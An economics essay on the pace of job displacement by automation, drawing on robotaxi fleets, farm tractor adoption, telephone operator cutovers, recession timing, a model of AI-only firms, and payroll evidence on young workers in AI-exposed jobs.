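A robotaxi company, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars, does not have to wait for private cars to wear out. It puts its own new cars on the street and competes with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whose cars still work but carry fewer people. Purchases equal retirements plus growth in the fleet. Everything such a company buys at first is growth, so the replacement rate does not limit how many cars it can buy.

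Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, increased its paid rides tenfold in less than two years, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Claire Yubin Oh reported for Sherwood News. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas that February. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that a Waymo spokesperson still gave the official weekly figure as "over half a million" in mid-November, although weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the second quarter, to 6 million.

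Waymo's fleet had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026. The company plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report relayed in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Meeting the 2026 target would mean adding 4,000 cars in about ten weeks, after adding roughly 1,000 in the previous ten months. That is possible if the cars are already on order, but Waymo's growth so far does not support the plan.

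At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo's 4,000 cars average about 125 each. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides in a 40-hour week, the fleet does the work of roughly 6,000 full-time drivers, or about one and a half per car. At the same pace, a fleet of 20,000 would do the work of about 31,000. These are upper estimates of the jobs displaced, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves.

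The number of robotaxis is a poor measure of job displacement when they drive many of their miles empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used filings with California's regulator to compare rides and miles. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But in the third quarter its cars drove 18 percent more miles than in the second and gave 3 percent fewer rides. They had no passengers for 47.9 percent of their third-quarter miles.

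Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been moving into position for new service areas, and a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly placed. Human drivers also cover empty miles between passengers, so the comparison with them is less unfavorable than it looks. A forecaster should still count rides. Waymo also still uses some human labor, since its remote staff helped its cars about four times per 100 rides.

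In China, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter of 2026 and had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, roughly a quarter of Waymo's pace in late November, and it may include test drives with a person on board. Fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent from one quarter to the next. A service can grow that fast in one city because it starts with few cars and has no old fleet to replace.

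Robotaxis will cause few layoffs among human drivers, because most American ride-hailing drivers are independent contractors who are paid by the trip and have no employer to dismiss them. If robotaxis took a fifth of a city's rides and every driver stayed, each would have a fifth fewer trips. Their income after expenses would fall by more than a fifth, because car payments and insurance stay the same when trips decline. Some drivers would then leave, until those who remained earned about as much as they could elsewhere.

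It is hard to tell how far this has already happened. Waymo's filings cover its own rides, not drivers' earnings, and those earnings could also fall because fares drop or more people sign up to drive. Comparing drivers' hours and hourly earnings between cities with and without robotaxis would give better evidence than counting drivers, because many work part-time.

New firms could enter trucking in the same way. A company running only driverless trucks could take freight from carriers whose trucks still had years of use left. With enough trucks, it would push freight rates down until some existing carriers could no longer cover their running costs and, by Salter's rule, parked their trucks. Aurora's planned switch from hauling freight to selling driving as a service would instead leave existing carriers to choose when to replace their old trucks.

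### What set the pace for farm tractors

All these routes depend on wages, the price of the new machine and how well it works. The spread of tractors on American farms between 1910 and 1960 is a good test of how much each factor matters, because it took decades and greatly reduced the number of farm workers. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The number of full-time-equivalent farm workers fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960.

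Many economists thought that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more of them in the later decades. Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one. Economists blamed shortages of credit, small farms and lack of information.

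In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether such obstacles are needed to explain why farmers were slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses, land and labor, and they choose the cheapest combination each year. They do not have to learn about tractors, borrow money or wait for a horse to grow old. Manuelli and Seshadri then fed in actual prices, wages, interest rates and tractor quality over time and compared the predicted number of tractors with the real one.

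"Frictionless Technology Diffusion: The Case of Tractors" builds an index of tractor quality from estimates of how much buyers paid for each feature of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955. The index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a tractor at the same price did far more work. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, barely changed from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labor than tractors for the same work, so rising wages made horses expensive to keep.

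The model reproduced the S-shaped curve, including the slow start and the rapid rise after 1940. The economists then changed one influence at a time:

- With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s.
- With quality held at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few tractors in every decade, and the gap was widest after 1940.
- With horse prices held at their 1910 level, the result hardly changed, because the price of the horse was a small part of the cost of working with one.

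Farmers were still raising horses while the total number fell, because for many of them a horse was still cheaper than a tractor. If the replacement rate had determined how fast they switched, they would have replaced every old horse with a tractor, as carriers in the nine-year example replace every old truck with a driverless one. The replacement rate is therefore only the fastest pace at which owners who never scrap early can switch, and for decades farmers switched more slowly.

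The model's fit is less impressive than it first appears, because Manuelli and Seshadri set its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in both 1910 and 1960. Only the years between and farm employment test the model, and its predictions of farm employment had a correlation of 0.73 with the data. They also averaged prices over five years, which they say partly makes up for leaving out adjustment costs. After 1940 the number of horses fell much more slowly than the model predicted, as one would expect if farmers kept using the animals they already owned. Slow replacement may therefore have kept horses on farms longer, even though it did not delay the adoption of tractors.

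The model also takes the improvement in tractors as given. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that the range of jobs a tractor could do mattered most. Early tractors could not drive between rows of corn without destroying the crop. A 1922 study found that they could handle 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A corn farmer still needed four to six horses for the rest, and those horses could work the whole farm, so a tractor would not have paid for itself.

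International Harvester began selling the Farmall, the first successful general-purpose tractor, in 1925. Gross compared counties and found that in the late 1920s tractors spread faster where farmers grew more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. He estimates that if the early models had spread as fast in corn counties as in wheat counties, tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been 25.7 percent higher in 1930, saving labor equal to about a tenth of the region's farm employment. Gross also doubts that credit was the main obstacle, since farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s despite very high foreclosure rates.

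The corn farmer's problem also applies to trucks. If a driverless truck still needs a person for bad weather or for the last miles to a warehouse, the carrier saves only part of the driver's cost. Suppose it saves half, or 51 cents a mile. The scrapping limit then falls from 74.5 cents to 23 cents, barely more than the cost of the equipment. A modest gap in what the truck can do could therefore rule out early scrapping, and closing that gap could suddenly make it profitable.

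Wages and prices currently discourage a fast switch. Drivers' wages rose 2.5 percent in 2025, slightly less than inflation, while tariffs made new trucks more expensive. The technology would have to improve enough to outweigh both. In the 1940s, farm wages rose while farmers were buying tractors, so farmers had more reason each year to give up their horses. Truck drivers' wages could fall instead, because displaced drivers will compete for the remaining jobs, and lower pay would make it worth keeping old trucks longer.

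## Why job loss can be sudden locally while slow nationally

A trucking company can replace its trucks with driverless ones one at a time, but a telephone company had to automate a whole exchange at once. An exchange connected up to 10,000 nearby subscribers, and operators, nearly all of them young women, put through each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. On the day of the change, technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires from the switchboards and join them to the automatic equipment. Changing a whole site or city from human to automatic operation at one time is called a cutover. American telephone companies took about 90 years to complete their cutovers, but each cutover immediately removed most of the local operators' work.

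### Ninety years to automate the exchanges

Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. It used electrical pulses from the caller's dial to connect the call. The first commercial system opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892 (Price 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T, whose Bell System served most American telephones, put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Price dates Bell's first fully automatic office to December 1921, but counting from then shortens the transition by only about two years.

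AT&T was slow to replace its operators despite having plenty of capital, making its own equipment and testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces part of the delay to how closely operators' work was tied to the rest of the business. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who could not reach their party, and AT&T had designed its telephone sets, directories and prices around them. To replace them, it needed new handsets and accounting methods, and it had to teach customers to dial. It also needed a new numbering system, because telephone numbers in large cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, and callers had no way to dial the name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers on the dial.

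Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model of the problem. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines its own task with switching, which all activities share. Automating either task lowers the activity's unit cost by α/2. Using the same technology for both tasks, manual or automatic, also lowers it by β. The last column of the table uses illustrative values.

| What the firm automates | Unit cost of an activity | Cost if α = 0.4 and β = 0.25 |
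|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.75 |
| Switching only | 1 − α/2 | 0.80 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.35 |

Automating only the switching raises the cost here because β is larger than α/2, even though the machine is cheaper at that task. The firm is better off changing everything or nothing. Changing everything takes a much larger investment, which is profitable only if the market is big enough or the technology good enough.

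Market size explains most of the remaining delay. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In a large city a call might pass through several operators, and each new subscriber made the work harder for every operator. Automatic switching therefore saved far more in large cities than in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service. The share was 79 percent for the next 50, 31 percent for cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent for the rest.

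The small companies that competed with AT&T adopted Strowger's automatic switch before AT&T did, mostly in rural areas, probably because it let them offer service around the clock. A village exchange had few operators to replace, but it could rarely afford to keep one on duty all night.

Price thinks AT&T changed its mind mainly because wages rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs, a sign of a tight labor market, did not automate sooner than others. But they compare cities with one another, so they could not detect the effect of a wage rise that hit every city at once.

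AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow to replace its manual exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, since the company could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher rates. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges and Australia took from 1912 to 1991, so the delay was not peculiar to AT&T. But a state postal service ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases cannot show how fast competing companies would have moved.

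### What a cutover did to operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured how jobs changed after the cutovers. AT&T had no complete list of cutovers, so they and their assistants went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and combined the reports with company records. Of the 2,922 cities in their sample, 332 had their first cutover by the April 1940 census. Their main analysis covers cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all their telephones at once. Using complete census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared the change in employment after each cutover with the change over the same years in cities of similar size that still had manual service.

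Most operators were white, American-born women, and many were under 25. The number of young women in this group working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a cutover and never recovered. The lost jobs were nearly 2 percent of all jobs these young women held in the city. The telephone companies kept some operators, mostly older ones, for long-distance calls, directory inquiries and emergencies. They also hired more clerks and mechanics, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) still find that local employment in the telephone industry fell by about 30 percent.

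Girls who reached working age after the cutover were about as likely to have a job as those in other cities. Among employed young women, the share who were operators fell by 1.52 percentage points, while the share in secretarial jobs rose by 0.54 points and the share in restaurants by 0.83, together replacing about nine tenths of the loss. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard, but teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, for less money. Newspapers also carried about 20 percent more advertisements for typists and waitresses after a cutover, so demand for these workers had probably risen.

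The estimates behind the finding that employment held up are imprecise. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs only at about the 10 percent significance level, which is weaker than the usual standard. The result also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted badly.

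Women who were already operators did worse. Historians usually cannot follow women from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records using family trees that volunteers had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and family status from the same neighborhoods.

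Ten years later, operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual share who stayed in the job. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who were working, the typical pay of their occupations had fallen by 5 percent, compared with a rise of 8 percent for operators in cities without a cutover. These figures use each occupation's median pay, so they miss any cut in what a woman earned compared with others in the same job.

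Operators who meant to stay for good bore the losses, although attrition could in theory have covered most of the cuts. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and a cutover took two to three years to prepare. At 40 percent a year, a company that stopped hiring permanent operators two years ahead would have had only 36 of every 100 left on the day, about as many as it still needed. Companies did use temporary operators in the months before a cutover. But the high turnover rate was an average over many women who stayed a year or two and some who meant to stay for good. The US Women's Bureau interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a 1933 report. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had work elsewhere, and the other 27, more than a third, had no work.

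### How local jumps add up to a smooth curve

Lawrence and Lowell are mill towns in Massachusetts, ten miles apart. Lawrence had its cutover in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. Worcester, a somewhat larger city in the same state, had its own in June 1930. Managers of AT&T's regional companies chose the dates, often for local reasons, and the spread of dates is what makes the national curve smooth. If city i has a share wᵢ of the country's telephones and switches at time Tᵢ, then

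national share on dial at time t = sum of wᵢ over all cities with Tᵢ ≤ t

Each city switched to dial telephones all at once, but cities switched in different years. The share of Bell System telephones with dial service rose from almost none in 1919 to 32 percent in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, or about 3 percentage points a year. If switching to dial removed 50 to 80 percent of the operators' work in a city, the country lost only about 1.5 to 2.4 percent of that work each year.

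Growth in telephone use more than made up for these local job losses. According to Price, the United States had around 178,000 operators in 1920, about 342,000 in the middle of the century, under 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. The later counts probably include operators at private switchboards in offices and hotels, but those can account for only part of the rise. For 30 years, then, anyone who looked only at national employment would have seen growth, while hundreds of towns had lost most of their young operators' jobs.

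The same arithmetic applies to the layoff threshold, the point at which job cuts exceed attrition. Suppose 1,000 plants each employ 100 people in some occupation. Each year 30 of the plants switch to the new machines, and each of those eliminates 60 jobs. The country loses 1.8 percent of the jobs in a year, far below an attrition rate of 10.5 percent, so a forecaster who works with national figures will predict no layoffs. But only about 10 people leave each of the 30 plants that year, so each plant lays off about 50, which makes about 1,500 layoffs nationwide.

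The other 970 plants lose about 10,200 people to attrition in the same year and have to replace them, which creates nearly seven openings for every person laid off. The national threshold is the right one only if the people in the 30 plants can get to those openings. Some telephone operators did move to exchanges in other cities, but a worker with a house and a family may not, and for that worker the attrition rate that matters is the local plant's. Advance notice helps only a little. If, two years before its cutover, a plant stops replacing workers who leave, it still has about 80 of its original 100 workers at the cutover and lays off 40 of them.

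Trucking is less prone to sudden local job losses because one driverless truck can work beside 99 ordinary ones. Any sudden losses would occur on single routes or at single terminals, for instance if a carrier moved all its freight between two cities to driverless trucks within a few months.

Factories, like telephone exchanges, tend to replace many machines at once. In *Machine Replacement and the Business Cycle*, Cooper, Haltiwanger and Power (1999) modeled a producer who decides whether to replace all its machines at once, and compared the predictions with data on individual plants. Plants did invest in bursts, and a burst was more likely when the economy was doing well and when the plant's equipment was old. Forecasts that ignored the age of plants' equipment still followed total investment quite well in most years. In the 1995 version of the paper, however, Cooper and colleagues warned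 of sizeable errors after large swings in investment, probably because a long slump leaves an unusual number of plants with old machines that they are ready to replace at the same time.

A constant replacement rate is a reasonable approximation for a whole country in ordinary years, but a poor one for a single town or for the years after a slump. Gourio and Kashyap (2007), in *Investment Spikes*, found in data from the United States and Chile that most of the variation in total investment comes from changes in how many plants are having a burst of investment. When investment rises, more plants are replacing their equipment, and more local workforces are affected in the same year.

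### Do recessions bunch the losses?

If firms also make the change at similar times, job losses become uneven nationally too. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argue that recessions have had this effect in the United States. They compared employment per head in routine middle-skill jobs, such as factory and clerical work, with employment per head in better- and worse-paid jobs through successive recessions. Routine jobs had been disappearing for decades, but 88 percent of the loss since the mid-1980s fell within a 12-month window around recessions.

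NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* explains that the lost jobs did not come back, while employment in the other groups either held up or soon recovered. Siu and Jaimovich found in *Jobless Recoveries* that after three earlier recessions, total employment began to rise within about four months on average. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, it kept falling long after output had begun to grow.

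A firm has good reasons to wait for a recession before automating. Reorganizing a plant interrupts production, which costs less when there are few orders. A firm that has already laid people off for lack of work can also automate without further layoffs by not hiring them back.

A hypothetical trucking company has 100 drivers and 100 trucks, replaces ten trucks a year with driverless ones, and loses 10.5 percent of its drivers a year to attrition. After two years of steady freight, it has 80 drivers and has laid off at most one. If a recession instead cuts freight by a fifth in the first year, the company parks its 20 oldest trucks, buys no new ones, and needs 20 fewer drivers. About ten leave anyway and about ten are laid off. When freight recovers in the second year, the company buys 20 driverless trucks to replace the parked ones. It ends up with 80 drivers in both cases, but the recession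 has turned about ten departures by attrition into layoffs. Those layoffs would appear in official statistics as a result of the recession, which in a sense they are.

Hershbein and Kahn found evidence that firms change their technology in recessions, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* They used a database of nearly all electronic job advertisements from around the 2007 to 2009 recession to compare metropolitan areas that were hit hard with those hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. It was largest in routine office occupations. Areas and firms that raised requirements more also increased their capital investment more, so both changes were probably part of the same reorganization. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption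 of technology and offshoring?*, the economists concluded that such episodes are hard on workers because many people's skills lose value at the same time.

The larger number of applicants in a slump would explain why employers asked for more in the first year or two, but hardly why they still did in 2015, when American unemployment was back to about 5 percent. Job advertisements are only indirect evidence about job loss, because an employer who starts asking for a degree may have automated the rest of the work, or may only want a better-qualified person to do the same job.

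Jaimovich and Siu found that routine job losses bunch in recessions, but some of that bunching would occur even if recessions had no effect on technology. Routine jobs are common in manufacturing and construction, which shrink more than other industries in a recession. This does not explain why the jobs did not come back. Trade and offshoring might, and the timing of the losses does not show how much was due to them and how much to machines.

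The evidence on investment is the hardest to reconcile with the recession argument. Cooper and colleagues and Gourio and Kashyap all find that plants buy machines mainly in good times. The Depression likewise slowed the spread of dial telephone service. This evidence and the recession argument can both hold if firms cut jobs in the recession and buy the machines in the recovery, as the trucking company does. For an embodied technology, a forecaster should then expect layoffs before purchases. The risk of early layoffs is greater for software automation, which a firm can introduce in the middle of a slump.

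### When AI-only firms replace human ones

So far each jump has come from an employer that automated its own site. Jobs can also disappear suddenly when a firm without workers takes the customers of one that has them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models when each kind of displacement should occur. In the model, firms choose how many people and how many AI agents to employ. People are in limited supply, but anyone can rent another copy of the AI at a fixed price. A firm's output depends on its members' skills and on how well they coordinate. Coordination determines how large the firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cancel the gains from growth.

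Let λ be the human share of a firm's members, from 0 (all AI) to 1 (all human), and let ā(λ) be the highest output per member that a firm with that share can reach at its best size. The shape of ā(λ) determines whether displacement is gradual or sudden.

If the curve is concave (bulges upwards), a mixture does better than the average of the two pure firms. This tends to happen when people and AI are good at different things. Imas and colleagues prove that, in this case, employment and the human share of firms change smoothly as AI improves smoothly. The result requires that every mixture have a single best size, with a common upper limit, and that there be enough workers and customers for firms of that size.

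Suppose a firm's work is half drafting and half checking, and its output is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two tasks, so a low average on either one lowers output disproportionately. People score 1 at drafting and 2 at checking. The AI scores 1.5 at drafting and gets steadily better at checking. A person and an AI agent cost the same and coordinate equally well. The scores come from one of the paper's illustrations, but the task names do not. As the AI improves at checking, the best mixture of people and AI agents changes as follows.

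| AI's score at checking | Human share of the firm |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 66% |
| 1.25 | 43% |
| 1.40 | 21% |
| 1.50 | 0% |

People lose the last of the jobs while they are still better at checking than the AI, because the firm no longer gains enough from their checking to make up for their weaker drafting. In general, nobody has a job once

1 + ā′(0)/ā(0) ≤ w/r

where w is the lowest wage people will accept, r is the cost of an AI agent and ā′(0) is the slope of the curve at the all-AI end. The left side is the value of adding one person to an all-AI firm, measured in AI agents.

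If the curve is convex, it sags in the middle, and mixtures do worse than the average of the two pure firms. One cause is that the better producer also coordinates better, so that each member of the other kind holds the whole firm back. The telephone company's switchboards posed a similar problem, since a half-automated business cost more to run than a fully manual one. In the convex case people and AI work in separate firms. Provided that all-AI firms are already in the market and both kinds of firm can reach their best size, everyone has a job as long as

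ā(0)/r < ā(1)/w

and nobody has one when the inequality is reversed.

Suppose some call centers employ people and others use AI agents. Each person handles ten calls an hour and will not work for less than $20 an hour, while an AI agent costs $10 an hour to run. The AI firms already serve part of the market, so their cost sets the price of a call. Competition makes the human firms pay their workers whatever is left of that price after other costs.

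| Calls an AI agent handles per hour | Price per call | Human wage per hour | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | $2.50 | $25.00 | all |
| 4.5 | $2.22 | $22.22 | all |
| 4.9 | $2.04 | $20.41 | all |
| 5.1 | $1.96 | none | none |

In this example, wages fall to the minimum people will accept before any jobs are lost. Forecasters worried about sudden job loss in an occupation should therefore track pay at least as closely as employment.

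A small improvement in AI can trigger sudden job loss, even if the AI gets no better at the task itself. In a simulation with 12 specialists, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's task skills constant and raise only its coordination score. All 12 keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when every human-only firm closes. The curve can also change from concave to convex as AI improves, so a slow decline in employment could end in a sudden one.

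A real labor market would probably not drop straight from full employment to none. The proposition assumes that all workers have the same skills and would accept the same minimum wage. If some call-center workers would accept $15 and others no less than $24, they would lose their jobs at different levels of AI ability, and employment would fall more gradually. The drop in the model is also sudden as AI ability rises, which need not mean sudden over time. The model leaves out customer contracts and the time AI firms would need to find computing power. Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts.

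They see some early support in online freelance markets, where one person often does a whole job alone and coordination hardly matters. Studies they cite found that freelancers' earnings and the number of jobs fell after generative AI arrived, and that the remaining jobs were more complex. This fits the idea that an AI service can replace a one-person business, although the market shrank and did not collapse.

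Larger organizations seem safer from this kind of replacement for now, because AI agents still work together badly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that the output of a team of agents grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent. These estimates probably understate what such teams are worth to a firm, because they leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason for using many agents at once.

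## Job loss where no machine has to be bought

Employers can use AI for customer support, programming, translation, copywriting and clerical work without replacing any machines. People in these jobs already work at computers and produce text, code or database entries. An AI model can read the same customer messages, source files and invoices over the same network. Employers rent the model for a monthly fee per user or by the amount of text it processes, and the supplier runs it in a data center.

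Renting AI software also changes when switching saves an employer money. A trucking company will pay less for self-driving while its old truck still runs than once the truck has worn out, but an office can switch without replacing its computers. Once the rental fee and setup cost fall below the wages saved, switching saves money at every desk, however new the computer. The equipment therefore doesn't limit job cuts, and only the record since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can show how fast employers actually cut jobs.

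### How fast use has spread

By late 2026, 25.0 percent of American business establishments used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in a note by Goldman Sachs economists and reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so older figures are not comparable.

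Surveys of employees give higher numbers, because anyone who uses a chatbot twice a year counts as a user. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent a few times a week or more, and 16 percent daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported figures of 50, 28 and 13 percent for six months earlier.

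Daily use is the most likely to change how many people an employer needs. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, a rise from 13 to 16 percent in half a year gives a speed parameter κ of about 0.5, though rounding in the percentages means it could be from 0.3 to 0.65. At 0.5, daily use would take nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, only a little less than the 11 years it would take a technology built into every new machine if the machines lasted ten years. A ceiling below 100 percent would make κ higher.

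Generative AI spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer had, although employers had to buy PCs and could rent the AI. The need to buy a machine was therefore probably not what slowed the PC most. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 39.4 percent used generative AI and 28 percent used it at work. PCs took three years to reach 20 percent, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, but generative AI's lead came from use at home.

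Counting users also overstates how much work AI does. In trucking, the work share is larger than the fleet share, but in offices AI's share of the work is smaller than the share of workers who use it, because most users hand it only a small part of their job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". According to Equitable Growth's summary of the study, which has the same title, more than half of workers use AI in 40 percent of occupations, and the share reaches 87 percent among computer and information research scientists. Yet a majority of workers use AI for fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks, and the share does not exceed 70 percent for any task. Use stays well below what the models could do because someone has to check for errors and because the models cannot reach some records.

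### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It matches job titles to occupations, sorts the occupations into five groups by exposure, and compares employment by age. Exposure is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could finish in half the time with a language model. It is high for software developers and customer service representatives, and low for truck drivers and nursing assistants.

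Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. On the same measure, the gap among young workers was 15 percent in July 2025. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, reported a 16 percent decline using data to September 2025, but that figure can't be compared with the 19 percent to show a trend because it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

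The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs. Separation rates, which count everyone who leaves an employer for any reason, fell for both groups after 2022. They fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs, the opposite of what one would expect if employers were dismissing people.

A simple calculation shows how a cut in hiring could produce these numbers. Nobody stays in the 22-to-25 age group for more than four years, so the group turns over like a stock of machines with a four-year life. Suppose everyone enters an exposed occupation at 22 and stays, and that from November 2022 employers took on 21 percent fewer newcomers than they would have if those jobs had kept pace. By July 2025, after 32 months, two thirds of the group would have joined since the cut, and the gap would be 14 percent, compared with a measured 15 percent.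 By June 2026 it would be 19 percent, the same as the measured gap.

A single lasting drop in hiring is therefore enough to explain a gap that widened for more than three years, even if AI's effect on hiring was not growing. In practice, though, some people join at 24 and others leave after a year, so the gap from a single drop would have levelled off sooner, and its continued widening would point to further cuts. The next year of data should help settle this, because a single drop cannot widen the gap beyond 21 percent.

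### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. They tested several other explanations:

- Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which might have hurt hiring in exposed jobs. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed groups at 18 percentage points. Controlling for remote work reduced it only slightly.
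- Exposed jobs employ more college graduates. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This may mean that graduates were having a bad few years for other reasons. It may also mean that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect.
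- Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic. Their employment rose about 13 points relative to other jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the boom, which leaves 17 to explain.

The strongest evidence that AI is responsible is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them, with no such decline where they mostly work on the task with it. The three economists separated these occupations using usage records from Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in the first kind of use, and the effect faded steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

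The ADP firms are larger than average and have more exposed jobs, so the result may not hold for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment grew from 2022 to 2024 for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs than for those in the least exposed.

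| Sector | ADP payroll data | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree on the sectors where most of the office work in question is done, but they differ widely on schools, hospitals and government. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain only part of that difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore plausible for white-collar firms but doubtful for the country as a whole.

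### Evidence from other data

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar decline in government records that link employers to employees in every state and industry. In the most exposed industries, hires of workers aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment dropped by 12 percent over ten quarters. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. The hiring identity predicts this recovery after a single step down in employment, because employers then go back to replacing everyone who leaves, but in a smaller workforce.

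The timing counts against AI as the explanation. Even in early 2024, only about 5 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Jobs*, a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. An employer that cut its intake in early 2023 could hardly have been replacing people with a tool it did not yet use. It might have expected AI to reduce its need for juniors, but interest rates were rising and the technology industry's pandemic hiring was ending at the same time. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment.

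Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not gets closer to the cause. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) does this with résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because hiring slowed, while senior employment kept rising. But firms choose whether to adopt, and one that advertises for AI specialists may already be reorganizing, or may be spending on engineers what it would have spent on trainees.

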